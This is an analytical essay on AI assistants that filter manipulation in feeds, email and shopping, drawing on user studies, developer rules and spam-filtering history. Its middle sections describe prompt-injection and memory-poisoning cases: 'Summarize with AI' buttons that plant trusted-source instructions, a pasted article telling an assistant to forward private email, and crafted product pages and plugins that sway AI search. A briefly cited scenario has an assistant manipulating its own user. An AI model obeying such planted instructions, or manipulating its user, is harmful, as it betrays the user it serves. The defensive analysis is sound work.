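In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) let users set the goal. They asked 400 people to design their own feed from 20,000 posts on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Participants first wrote a description of what they wanted to see. About half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics, and qualities such as tone. The others wrote a second description using a short list of the same considerations.

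A language model discarded irrelevant posts and rated the rest against each description. Participants then rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds and said which feed they preferred.

| Second feed based on | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written list of considerations | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 50% of the posts in their first feed and 56% of those in the interview feed. The share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. The interviewer often drew out something obvious that the participant had left unsaid. For example, one person asked for sports scores and injury reports and got a feed mostly about soccer. The interviewer asked which leagues mattered, and the new feed covered American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

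The interviews could also make a feed too narrow. Some participants found their feeds repetitive, and one who had asked for Star Wars posts got fewer of them after adding other preferences. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could help someone describe a feed that those posts could not fill.

Neither feed used engagement or a platform's own selection, so the experiment resembles the case in the worked example where an assistant can choose from all 1,000 posts. But both feeds came from the user's own descriptions, so the experiment shows only that people get a somewhat better feed when something helps them say what they want. It does not show that they would prefer that feed to a platform's usual one.

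### Steering the platform's own feed

Compass (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension designed to steer the existing recommender on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. The user writes down what she wants to see more of, such as science facts, and what she wants to avoid, such as video games. While she scrolls, Compass prompts her to say whether borderline videos fit her wishes, and it may suggest a new preference when she dislikes something.

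Compass removes unwanted videos before they appear and can insert wanted ones. It also sends false signals to YouTube's recommender. If fewer than 6% of a user's videos over 48 hours match something they asked for, Compass opens a background tab and searches for, watches and likes suitable videos, so that YouTube recommends more of them. The user doesn't have to steer the algorithm through their own behaviour, though YouTube could try to detect the simulated viewing.

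Eight people used Compass for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Seven others used a simpler version that adjusted the feed once when they added a preference and left any later adjustments to them. In the Compass feeds, 49.3% of videos matched what users had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3% in the other group. Compass users spent 58.7% of their watch time on such videos, compared with 21.0% in the other group.

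Most of the advantage seems to come from not relying on users to maintain their settings. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average, while the seven people in the other group made one refinement in total. One of the seven forgot the system was there. The same could happen with any defensive assistant that depends on people to keep a settings page up to date.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw. But both versions removed videos that users had asked to avoid, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether removal works. Compass users felt significantly more in control of their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not statistically significant. The study had 15 participants, recruited through personal connections and word of mouth, so even the large differences are only suggestive.

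### Whose goals, and for how long

| Trial | Who chose the goal | How long people used the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Warden | Researchers | One session |
| DISARM | Researchers | One session |
| Reranking on X | Researchers | Ten days |
| Feed interviews | Users | One session |
| Compass | Users | Up to five sessions in ten days |

The choice of goal affects what counts as an error. In the warden's investment task, the researchers told participants to maximise their returns, so choosing a safer fund counted as a bad decision. A real investor might care more about avoiding a large loss, and a warden that encouraged caution could serve that investor well. Some of the 8.6-point penalty may therefore come from the assigned goal. When users set their own goals, researchers have no right answer to score against and have to rely on ratings or on how well the feed matches a request.

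The trials were also too short to show how much lasting harm the defences prevent. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, most of the change in opinion had faded within months. If the changes in belief in the DISARM study faded as quickly, most of the 12-point protection would disappear too. A warden's benefit is less likely to fade when it affects decisions that are hard to reverse, such as hiring someone or handing over private files.

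## Assistants in use: incidents, developers' rules and what users say

In the warden and DISARM trials, researchers wrote the manipulator's instructions. Companies have also tried to influence assistants that people use every day, and Microsoft (2026) documented one of their methods in February.

### Buttons that plant recommendations

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft's security researchers found that some of these requests also included instructions to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or to recommend it first, in later conversations. Assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT can save facts and preferences between conversations, so one click could affect answers weeks later.

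The researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive requests were written to store a whole sales pitch in the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools marketed as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

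This goes further than generative engine optimisation, because the seller's words reach the assistant inside the user's message. If the user of the morning digest clicked such a button on a laptop review site last month and her assistant saved the instruction, it may now treat the site as one she has asked it to trust. The models in the ABxLab experiments treated a single stated preference almost as an absolute rule, so a planted preference could have a large effect.

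Microsoft says that its assistant, Copilot, blocks known patterns of injected instructions, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete what it remembers. In several cases, behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred. Microsoft also advises people to check where a link leads and to review their assistant's memory, though it concedes that users who suspected a problem wouldn't know how to check.

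### What the count leaves out

These findings show that ordinary companies try to plant recommendations, but not how often they succeed. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, but gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many answers changed. Its story about a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a planted memory is invented.

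The missing figures could greatly change the estimate of how many recommendations these buttons alter. Suppose 10,000 people see a button and 2% click it. If the assistant saves the instruction half the time, 100 people now have it in memory. If a fifth of them later ask a relevant question, and the planted memory changes one answer in four, the button has altered five recommendations. If the provider's protections cut the share of instructions saved from 50% to 2%, the button alters only 0.2 recommendations, or one for every 50,000 people who see it, yet Microsoft would have counted the company once in either case.

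The count of 31 companies also covers only links that people received by email, so it misses buttons on pages that nobody emailed. Microsoft has commercial reasons to stress both the threat and the protection, since it sells the security software it suggests for finding these links and runs one of the assistants they target.

Second-hand accounts can be even less reliable. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives the number of companies as over 50, but Microsoft found about 50 requests from 31 companies. The summary also treats biased recommendations as a result of the practice, although Microsoft had shown only that companies were aiming for them. Both changes may have been unintentional, but an assistant that relayed the entry faithfully would repeat them.

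### Whose instructions count

Developers publish rules for how their models should treat such material. OpenAI's rules are called the Model Spec, and the current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the Model Spec is now based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. The blogger thezvi compared this version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

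OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out that ranking. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its settings for a particular product, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's requests. Below these are default guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. Web pages, emails and other material the assistant retrieves have no authority. If a laptop page contains hidden text telling assistants to rank that laptop first, the model should ignore it unless OpenAI, the developer or the user has told it to follow the page.

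As an exception, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* allow a model to sometimes treat retrieved material as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a user who asks for help with a recipe presumably wants the assistant to follow the recipe's steps.

OpenAI's ranking applies to instructions, but most of the influence in the shopping experiments came from claims. A claim that a product is a best seller does not tell the assistant to do anything, so a model could follow the ranking perfectly and still be just as easy to persuade.

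The summary buttons exploit a different gap, since their instruction arrives with the user's authority. OpenAI anticipated something similar in an example where a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for help summarising it. The pasted text ends with a line telling the assistant to search her email for sensitive information and forward it to a stranger. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant helps with the summary, points out the odd instruction and asks whether she meant it. The general rule is to ask before any potentially harmful action when the origin of an instruction is unclear. Forwarding private data is obviously harmful, but remembering a website as a trusted source looks harmless, so a model might not ask.

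The current version's new guidance on using context and memory, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), could help more. A model comparing job offers may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. If someone had planted a note in the assistant's memory calling one review site trustworthy, the assistant would have to disclose that it put that site first because of the note. The user could then delete the note, even if the manipulation had gone undetected.

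### Relay, warn or advocate

OpenAI's examples do not form a single policy on third-party material. The first four below come from the 2025 version, and the last comes from the current version, as quoted by thezvi.

| Situation | What OpenAI wants the assistant to do | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| A company's internal page, followed at the user's request, includes steps that weaken security | Describe the suspicious steps and ask for confirmation | Warn |
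| A web page asks for the user's tax details in a link | Look for better sources and give official ones | Remove |
| A user short of money is curious about upgrading ChatGPT | Compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough | Advise in the user's interest |
| A customer asks a shop's assistant for a rival's product | Decline and offer the shop's similar products | Serve the shop |
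| A user who has called herself a committed Democrat asks about a court ruling | Give supporters' and critics' views, without a slant she has not requested | Report both sides |

The third and fourth rows show that one model can serve different parties. OpenAI bars its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. But a shop that builds an assistant on the same model counts as a developer, so its instructions rank above users'. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, the model could be close to an agent advocate in ChatGPT and work for the seller in the shop's chat window. OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose out in an open market.

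OpenAI also prohibits using its models for manipulation, which limits what a developer can demand. That may be why GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the company's preferred option in Jiang and colleagues' customer-service experiments. An assistant is still allowed to favour a shop's own products, so users need to know whose assistant they are talking to.

The current text is more explicit about autonomy than any of these examples. It rules out a model that only follows instructions literally, and also one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that risks paternalism or worse. A model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, or suggest that she might regret an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also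 lists helping users make their own decisions among the framework's aims.

OpenAI allows an assistant to appeal to a user's reflective goals but not to enforce them. This matters most for users who want protection from their own impulses. Suppose a user tells her assistant in January to keep limited-time offers out of her digest, then asks in March to see an airline's sale. Under the rule thezvi describes, the assistant should check whether she means to set aside her earlier instruction, and show her the sale if she says so. Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, with at least considerable friction to undo a rule. A filter that one sentence can switch off may do little for someone who acts on impulse. A rule that was harder to undo would protect her better, but it would also get in her way if her circumstances changed and she had a good reason to see the offer.

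OpenAI's published changes on wellbeing and engagement mostly concern how the assistant itself draws users in. Its release notes describe a rule, added in October 2025, against language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. An update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 also reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". The second change shows that an assistant can pick up the habits of an attention-seeking feed without any outside party's help. An assistant without these habits could still deliver a digest made up entirely of posts that X had chosen for engagement.

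Anthropic guides its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. Thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. Written rules make it easier to predict and check how an assistant will handle a borderline statement such as "only two left", while relying on character leaves more to the model's judgement.

Neither approach shows what models do in practice. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Infobae reports the same caveat for the current version. Experiments such as those on shopping agents are better evidence of how models behave.

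### The morning digest under these rules

OpenAI's closest example to the inbox case is a user who asks the assistant to clean up her email. OpenAI prefers a reply that offers to list her unopened newsletters before unsubscribing her, and to archive old promotions instead of deleting them. This suggests that an assistant writing the digest may set the fundraising appeal aside, provided it tells the user and she can get it back. A line such as "one charity appeal left out" would take up little space and make a mistaken omission easy to correct. Users can now explicitly waive this caution, because OpenAI has moved its rule on side effects to the level that users can override.

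The feed is a harder case because this guidance does not cover a political slant that is already in the source. Under the court example, the assistant must not add a slant of its own, and Infobae confirms that a model should not infer that the user wants one from what it thinks the user wants to hear. To correct the false impression of local opinion in the bypass example, an assistant would have to look beyond the feed or tell the user how X had selected the posts.

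In the laptop case, the assistant must ignore hidden instructions under the rules but otherwise has a lot of discretion. It could report the stock notice as the shop's claim. If the user then asked it to buy immediately because only two were left, the guidance on overlooked consequences would support reminding her that the seller benefits if she hurries. The assistant should still place the order if she confirms.

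OpenAI's default is therefore between relaying and warning, and it protects users more against security threats than against salesmanship. Users can get a more defensive assistant by asking for one, unless a developer's instruction prevents it. Under the conduit view, assistants should protect users without being asked, which would help people who have never thought about how a feed or a shop selects its items.

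### Raising what the source leaves out

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a more active role for the model. It includes draft text that a developer could add to its own rules. Under this text, the model advises the user, who makes the decision. The model can raise an important consideration that the user has missed, but it should do so openly, with words such as "One thing that I'll flag separately", and should not press the point.

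The draft also bases the decision to speak up on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be. One test is whether she would thank the assistant "either now or in hindsight". In the digest, the deadline on a small donation probably wouldn't justify a comment. A $1,000 laptop might justify one sentence about who benefits from the stock notice, and an investment offer in the inbox would justify more.

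The author wrote four scenarios and compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the desired responses. In one, an executive has to divide computing power between four teams and attaches a document of each team's plans and requests. The models discussed the document's details and seldom questioned whether a meeting full of lobbying was a good way to decide. Each team had an interest in what its part of the document included. An assistant that discusses only what such a document covers passes on its writers' choice of topics, much as a summary of a feed passes on the platform's choice of posts.

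This is weak evidence, because one author spent a couple of days on the exercise and judged the answers against personal preferences. The scenarios also concern important decisions, where an interruption does little harm compared with a mistake. The same habit in a daily digest could soon become tiresome, and the author worries about models seeming preachy or irritating.

A more basic objection is that the assistant may bring in its own aims. The draft assumes that the model has a view about what is good for society as well as for the user. In another scenario, a legislative aide asks which health bills to prioritise, and the ideal answer also recommends attention to a pandemic preparedness bill that does not fit her criteria well. That consideration comes from the model, and ultimately from whoever trained it. OpenAI's stricter rules forbid the model to adopt additional goals or act as an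 enforcer of morality. Forethought's safeguard is to have the model disclose that the bill falls outside the aide's criteria, so that she can easily dismiss the suggestion.

### The browser as a precedent

Web browsers already stand between users and other people's material. In a 2025 blog post, Hidde describes a draft note by the architecture group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. The note defines a web user agent, such as a browser, as software that interacts with websites on its user's behalf, even if it only displays them. It gives such software duties of protection, honesty and loyalty. Hidde argues that people should look for the same qualities in AI systems that pass on information from the web.

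An assistant that opens X and an online shop to compile the digest fits this definition. The three duties could be read as requiring more than accurate relaying. Protection would mean guarding the user against hidden instructions and scams. Honesty would mean keeping the "sponsored" label and saying that the digest includes only five of 200 posts. Loyalty would rule out favouring a laptop because its maker paid.

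The duties of protection and honesty can also conflict. Protecting the user might mean leaving out a high-pressure appeal, while being honest means telling the user that it arrived. Browsers often avoid this conflict by leaving the choice to the user. As Hidde notes, they may let people block advertisements or display a site in a different style, but a user who does neither sees roughly what the publisher sent. An assistant writing a digest can't fully copy this approach, because it has to leave out most of the material even if the user has expressed no preference.

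Hidde worries mainly that an assistant is much harder to inspect than a browser. An assistant can reword a page or change its meaning, and a user who never visits the original can't compare the two. Links to the sources would help users check individual claims but would not show which posts or products the assistant had left out.

### What users say they want

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how AI models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, found that they largely agreed, and changed some of its rules where they differed. This is some evidence that users find the general approach acceptable, although OpenAI was assessing its own document. Broad agreement with the Model Spec does not show whether people would rather have an assistant filter their inbox or flag what is in it.

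Answers to a direct survey question would depend heavily on its wording. Many people would probably say yes to "Should your assistant protect you from manipulation?" and no to "Should your assistant decide which of your emails you see?", although both could describe the same filter. A better survey would show people three versions of the same inbox, with a charity's appeal included, marked as a pressure tactic, or left out with a note. It would also vary the sender, since someone who wants scams removed may still want to see every message from a charity she supports.

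Respondents would also need to know how often the filter makes mistakes. People who liked the idea of warnings might reject them if most were false, which can happen even with a fairly accurate detector when manipulation is rare.

What people say may also differ from what they keep using. In the Compass study, people left to adjust their own feeds rarely did. Researchers could apply Forethought's test of whether a user would be thankful in hindsight by asking the same people twice, once when they receive the digest and again a week later, after they have seen what the assistant left out.

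## Arms races: models and the record of earlier filters

The arms-race objection is that a filter protects people less as persuaders adapt, and that costs rise on both sides. Even if a filter keeps working, it might then cost more than it is worth.

How quickly and cheaply developers can repair a filter matters more than how fast it loses effectiveness. Suppose a hypothetical filter stops 80% of manipulative messages on release and loses half of its remaining effect every three months. Without updates, it stops an average of 27% over its first year. Updates that restore the full 80% raise that average to 58% if made every three months and to 71% if made monthly.

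### A spammer who knows the filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled filtering as a game and tested the model on email spam. One round has three steps:

1. A filter learns from old mail how much more common each word is in spam than in ordinary messages. It adds up these weights for every new message and blocks the message if the total is too high.
2. The spammer, who knows the weights, finds the cheapest changes that bring the total below the limit. He makes them if they cost less than he gains from delivery.
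3. The developer works out which changes the spammer will make. For each innocent-looking message, the updated filter also takes into account the chance that it is disguised spam.

The test used 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message delivered and lost one for each word added or replaced. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through.

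| Spammer's tactic | Original filter | Updated filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Adding harmless words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The original filter became useless when the spammer added words, as the objection predicts, but updating it fully restored its protection. The update only partly restored protection when the spammer used synonyms instead. The updated filter missed 34% of that spam, compared with 20% before the spammer adapted, even though the developer knew exactly what the spammer was doing. The synonym result is more worrying for assistants, because a language model can reword a sales page in seconds without changing its meaning.

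When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding contest for many rounds, it never settled. Words that looked innocent became suspicious once spammers used them. Spammers then dropped those words, which made them look innocent again, and later went back to them. The updated filter's performance alternated between two levels with no lasting decline, and it stayed well above an ordinary filter's in every round.

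The spammer in the experiment had the advantage of knowing the filter's weights, but he could use only tactics the developer had already thought of. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the filter an unrealistic assumption and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it. They found efficient methods for filters that simply add up weights, and demonstrated them on spam data. Keeping such a filter's weights secret may therefore only delay an attacker.

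### Raising the bar

Some of the people who adapt to a filter deserve to pass it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects students by the number of books in their homes, which predicts how well they will do. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

In the model, the school publishes its rule first. Each family knows the rule and changes its behaviour if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. The school wants to classify families by the number of books they owned before any change.

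Suppose, for example, that the school wants families with more than 100 books, acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, and a book costs 0.05 units. A family will then buy up to 39 books to get in, since 40 would use up the whole gain. If the school requires 100 books, every family with more than 60 can qualify. Raising the requirement to 140 makes the selection accurate again, because only families with more than 100 can reach it, but a family with 110 must then buy 30 more that nobody will read. An assistant that demanded more reviews before it trusted a shop could place a similar burden on honest shops.

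Hardt and colleagues prove that efficient methods can get very close to the best possible accuracy when the costs of change have a fairly simple structure, as they do here. For arbitrary costs, even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed mathematical conjecture is false.

They also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. If a spammer's message exists to spread a link to malware, removing the link defeats its purpose. A classifier that accounted for what spammers lose by changing their messages outperformed a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming and the losses were estimated roughly. For a defensive assistant, this suggests that a filter based on wording will quickly become outdated, because rewording is easy. A filter based on something the persuader can't give up,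 such as the request for money or the higher price, should last longer.

Developers may prefer to keep their rules secret, but Hardt and colleagues note that rules can leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who have to estimate an unpublished rule from examples. A company that sells a laptop could collect many examples by repeatedly asking a public assistant about that laptop.

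### Two sellers and one assistant

Competition gives persuaders another reason to adapt. In an invented game, two sellers each choose between a plain page and one crafted to sway assistants. The table gives one seller's profit.

| | Rival's page is plain | Rival's page is crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Own page is plain | 5 | 2 |
| Own page is crafted | 7 | 3 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each seller earns more by crafting its page, whatever the rival does. Both therefore craft and earn 3 each, although each would earn 5 if both kept their pages plain.

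Now add a filter that catches a crafted page with probability *q*, and let a caught page earn nothing. A seller facing a plain rival has no reason to craft if

7 × (1 − *q*) ≤ 5

This holds once *q* reaches 2/7 (about 29%), so even a filter that misses 70% of crafted pages can keep two honest sellers from crafting theirs. Reversing an established race takes a slightly higher *q*. If nobody picks up the caught page's sales, so that the other seller earns what it would against a plain page, crafting still pays against a crafting rival until *q* reaches about 31%.

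False positives raise the threshold because they reduce the reward for publishing plain pages. If the filter also removes 10% of plain pages, *q* has to reach 36%. A filter that removes plain and crafted pages equally often does not deter publishers from crafting pages.

Sellers can also pay to evade the filter. With *q* at 50%, a crafted page competing with a plain one earns only 3.5. If a new technique cuts *q* to 25%, the crafted page earns 7 × 0.75 = 5.25, so crafting is worthwhile again only if the technique costs less than 0.25.

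- At a cost of 0.30, neither seller uses the technique, and both earn 5 with plain pages.
- At a cost of 0.10, both sellers craft and evade. They earn about 2.9 each, slightly less than the 3 they would earn with no filter at all.

The objection predicts the second outcome. The sellers have paid for evasion, the developer has paid for the filter, and the plain pages are gone. But users still have some protection, because the filter catches a quarter of the crafted pages. With these numbers, a small difference in the price of evasion decides which outcome occurs, and cheap language models probably lower that price.

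### Crafted pages in AI search

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar dilemma in two commercial products. The researchers asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four competing products, and varied how many of the product pages contained text designed to make the assistant favour that page's product. Each seller had a reason to attack, but as attacks spread, recommendations fell for all the products. According to Buecheler and colleagues, the research also found that attacks worked more often when their wording overlapped with the user's request.

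Attackers could also influence which source a model consulted. In one test, Claude 3 Opus could choose among several news plugins (add-on tools). One claimed to give balanced results from many providers, and each of the others relied on a single provider, such as CNN or the BBC. The model chose the multi-provider plugin by default, but a news provider could override that choice with a manipulative plugin.

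Those models are now outdated, and the particular attacks may no longer work. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) examines the incentives to attack, which could outlast any one model. It models the contest as a repeated prisoner's dilemma among content providers, and accounts for the cost of attacks, their chance of success, the weight providers give to future profits and the damage to the market. It concludes that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate.

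This differs from the two-seller game, where catching 29% of crafted pages was enough, because a caught page in that game earns nothing. If the assistant instead ignores the crafted text and treats the page as plain, the seller loses nothing when an attack fails. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* against a plain rival then earns 5 + 2*p* on average, which is more than the 5 a plain page earns whenever *p* is above zero.

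A cap can weaken restraint between sellers who compete month after month. Without a filter, each seller might keep its page plain because crafting once would lead the rival to craft in every later month. This threat deters crafting if sellers value next month's profit at least 50% as much as this month's. If failed attacks are harmless and only half of attacks succeed, the rival's retaliation also works only half the time, and the required figure rises to 57%.

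Whether a filter deters sellers from writing manipulative pages depends on what happens to a page when it is caught. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* suggests making manipulation require more and more computation, and building reputation systems that reward long-term cooperation. An assistant could also leave a manipulative page out of its results for some time. But a penalty makes false positives more harmful and gives sellers a reason to plant manipulative text in the reviews on a rival's page.

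### Spam, search and ad blocking

Early spam filters worked well. Then, as Dalvi and colleagues recount, spammers added innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. Developers changed their filters to catch these tricks, and spammers invented others. In 2004 the only remedy was to keep rebuilding filters by hand, so developers bore much of the burden.

Users were also worse off, because a filter that rarely blocks real mail has to let more spam through. Dalvi and colleagues treated blocking a real message as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as delivering a spam message. Raising this penalty from 10 to 1,000 increased the number of spam messages that got past the updated filter from 93 to 164 out of 481, even though the spammer was only adding words.

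The users in this experiment were still much better off with an updated filter than with the original one, which let all 481 through. The numbers cover one mailing list and a simplified spammer, so they are a poor guide to the history of spam. More than 20 years later, mail providers still filter spam by default and people still rely on email. This suggests that filters have been worth using, although new laws and better ways of verifying senders may also have helped.

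Search engines went through a similar contest with website owners, who manipulated pages and links to raise their rankings. The search engines changed their ranking methods to push those pages down again. Dalvi and colleagues cite two press articles from November 2003, one about retailers rising in Google's results while their rivals complained, and the other about website owners trying to understand a ranking change known as the "Florida" update. The uncertainty probably cost honest businesses money as well as manipulative ones. Users kept a working search engine, and a ranking that never changed would presumably have served them worse. But the contest did not clean up the web, since Lazar and colleagues still listed content farms among the sources polluting online information in 2024.

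Users chose their own ad blockers. Much of the burden fell on the volunteers who maintained the blocking lists and on publishers, who lost advertising revenue and paid for tools to detect blockers. Such a tool can load a dummy advertisement and check whether it appears. Users saw fewer advertisements, but some publishers refused to show them pages until they switched the blocker off. Part of the contest ended when some advertisers agreed to pay for exemptions.

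Ad blocking may make filtering look easier than it is, because a blocker can usually remove an advertisement and leave the article intact. An assistant can't remove the persuasion from a claim such as "up to 18 hours" and leave the information intact, because the same words convey both.

Comparison shopping is a closer precedent for an assistant that relays information. Dalvi and colleagues mention that merchants continually changed their websites so that price-collecting programs called shopbots could not read them. Sellers can therefore have reason to resist an assistant even if it only relays what they publish.

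### Getting filters in place before persuasion improves

AI safety researchers debated personal filters on online forums years before today's assistants. Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 period, that persuasion is unusually easy to train because a developer can ask people what they think after a conversation. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. Checking whether an explanation is correct often requires an expert, so persuaders may have a lasting advantage in training data.

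Barnes was most hopeful about two remedies. One was to learn which AI systems manipulate people and ban them or add disclaimers. The other was to build systems that separate manipulative content from useful information, so that individuals could filter what they read. Barnes also suggested a browser extension that would edit text and video to keep the ideas but remove the powerful rhetoric.

Timing is central to the argument. Trustworthy filters could protect people who adopt them before a "point of no return", after which whoever controls the most persuasive systems could take over any effort to check whether AI systems are truthful. On this view, the arms race is a reason to adopt filters early. But this assumes that an early filter can keep up as persuasion improves, which the objection denies.

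The filter could also start persuading its user. In one of Barnes's scenarios, an assistant is so reliable in daily life that its user trusts it on questions she cannot check, reads its personalised news summaries and becomes locked in to the product. Barnes gave a 30% chance that this would become technically possible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods, but called such numbers "very made-up".

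The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers, and political canvassing seemed to have small effects. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI models have larger effects, though mostly short-lived ones.

In a reply to the essay, Kokotajlo argued that the danger does not depend on charismatic chatbots, because recommender systems and tools for analysing audiences already influence people. He described a scenario for 2026 in which AI had made censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubled the effect of an hour of slanted media. It is now 2026, but experiments on single conversations cannot show whether that doubling happened. He also called for research to track the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over time. Tracking defences in the same way would help show which side is gaining.

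In *decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano hoped that AI systems could compete on people's behalf while people worked out what they wanted, shielded from that competition. He saw persuasion as a difficult case because the conversations that help people think also give others a chance to manipulate them. He suggested, among other things, an agreement not to use certain kinds of manipulation. Wei Dai replied in a comment that almost nobody was working on how to define manipulation or enforce such agreements.

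In the two-seller game, if both sellers agreed to keep their pages plain, each would earn a profit of 5 instead of 3 and avoid the expense of an evasion contest. Each would still be tempted to break the agreement, so someone would have to detect crafted pages. Filters could help enforce the agreement in this way, as well as protect users directly.

### A race that is already under way

A defender of filtering can reply that sellers already compete to influence assistants and that users have no defense. Microsoft found 31 companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, and rewritten product descriptions raised sales in the ACES marketplace. In the two-seller game, both sellers craft their pages even without a filter. The right comparison is therefore between the same contest with and without a filter.

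This reply answers the charge that filters start the race, but not the charge that they make it consume more resources. Nor does it show that users gain overall. A filter that catches a quarter of crafted pages could still leave users worse off if it wrongly removes enough good ones, or if users trust the remaining pages too much.

However, a filter trained on current tactics may fail on new ones. Dalvi and colleagues' original filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it, and Jiang and colleagues' detectors struggled with kinds of vulnerability they had not been trained on. The trials of defensive assistants were too short to show how senders would adapt.

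General-purpose models may stay effective longer than detectors trained on fixed examples. Wachowiak and colleagues' wardens followed about a page of instructions, which a developer can revise in minutes, and helped even when they were weaker than the adviser. A defender may also be able to copy the attacker's method. If a persuader drafts 20 messages and uses a model to pick the most effective, a warden with an equally good model could predict how strongly that message will affect the user. But a strong predicted effect wouldn't show that the message is manipulative, because good arguments are effective too.

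The persuader also has the advantage of moving last. A seller can test messages against a public assistant until one gets through, while the assistant has to judge each new message as it arrives. Hardt and colleagues' work suggests relying on evidence that is hard to fake. A seller can easily reword "only two left", but the rewording doesn't change the price of the same laptop at another shop, which the assistant can look up.

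## Who controls the filter: evidence from markets and law

An assistant can check a seller's claim against the price at another shop only if that shop gives it access. The check helps the user only if the company behind the assistant has no reason to hide the result. The gatekeeper objection is that this company would gain the power platforms hold now, and that users would find it harder to notice. A shopper on Amazon can see the sponsored laptops and scroll past them, but someone reading a five-line digest can't tell what the assistant left out.

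This power is worth a lot of money. Amazon is expected to sell nearly $84 billion of advertising in 2026, much of it to merchants who pay for a higher place in search results, according to The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* Morgan Stanley forecasts that AI agents will handle $190 billion to $385 billion of online shopping in the United States in 2030, according to JawaPos' *Amazon dan Meta Bahas Pencabutan Blokir Muse* (2026). If sellers paid the agents' owners 5% of those sales for prominence, the owners would collect about $10 billion to $19 billion a year.

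### The case for agent advocates

Kapoor and colleagues share the worry about gatekeepers, but they see it as a reason to build assistants that serve only their users. They expect most early agents to be platform agents, mainly for commercial reasons. The big platforms already have the users, and they can train agents on those users' everyday tasks. People find it convenient to get an assistant from a company they know. The platforms also want a return on the billions they have spent on AI, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. Newer companies such as OpenAI and xAI might displace the big platforms, but Kapoor and colleagues think these companies want to become platforms too.

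They argue that a platform agent could do more harm than a feed or a shop. Targeted advertising relies on small average effects across millions of people, but an agent that handles a user's mail, shopping and calendar could tailor its influence to her. She would check less herself, so the agent could favour products from its owner or from paying vendors with less risk of her noticing. The owner could also enforce its rules by having the agent refuse certain actions. After several years she would find it hard to leave, because no rival's agent would have the same information about her.

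An agent advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could read a platform on the user's behalf, remove targeted advertising and block tracking. It could also merge several social feeds, or run a group chat across competing messaging services, which would make it easier to leave any one platform. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an advocate could also read an article, judge whether it was worth a small fee, and provably delete the text if it was not.

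They propose several measures to make advocates viable:

- **Open models and computing power.** Governments would fund capable models that anyone can run, so that an advocate's developer would not depend on a platform's goodwill.
- **Access and portability.** Competition regulators would stop platforms from blocking agents, and users could take their data to another provider.
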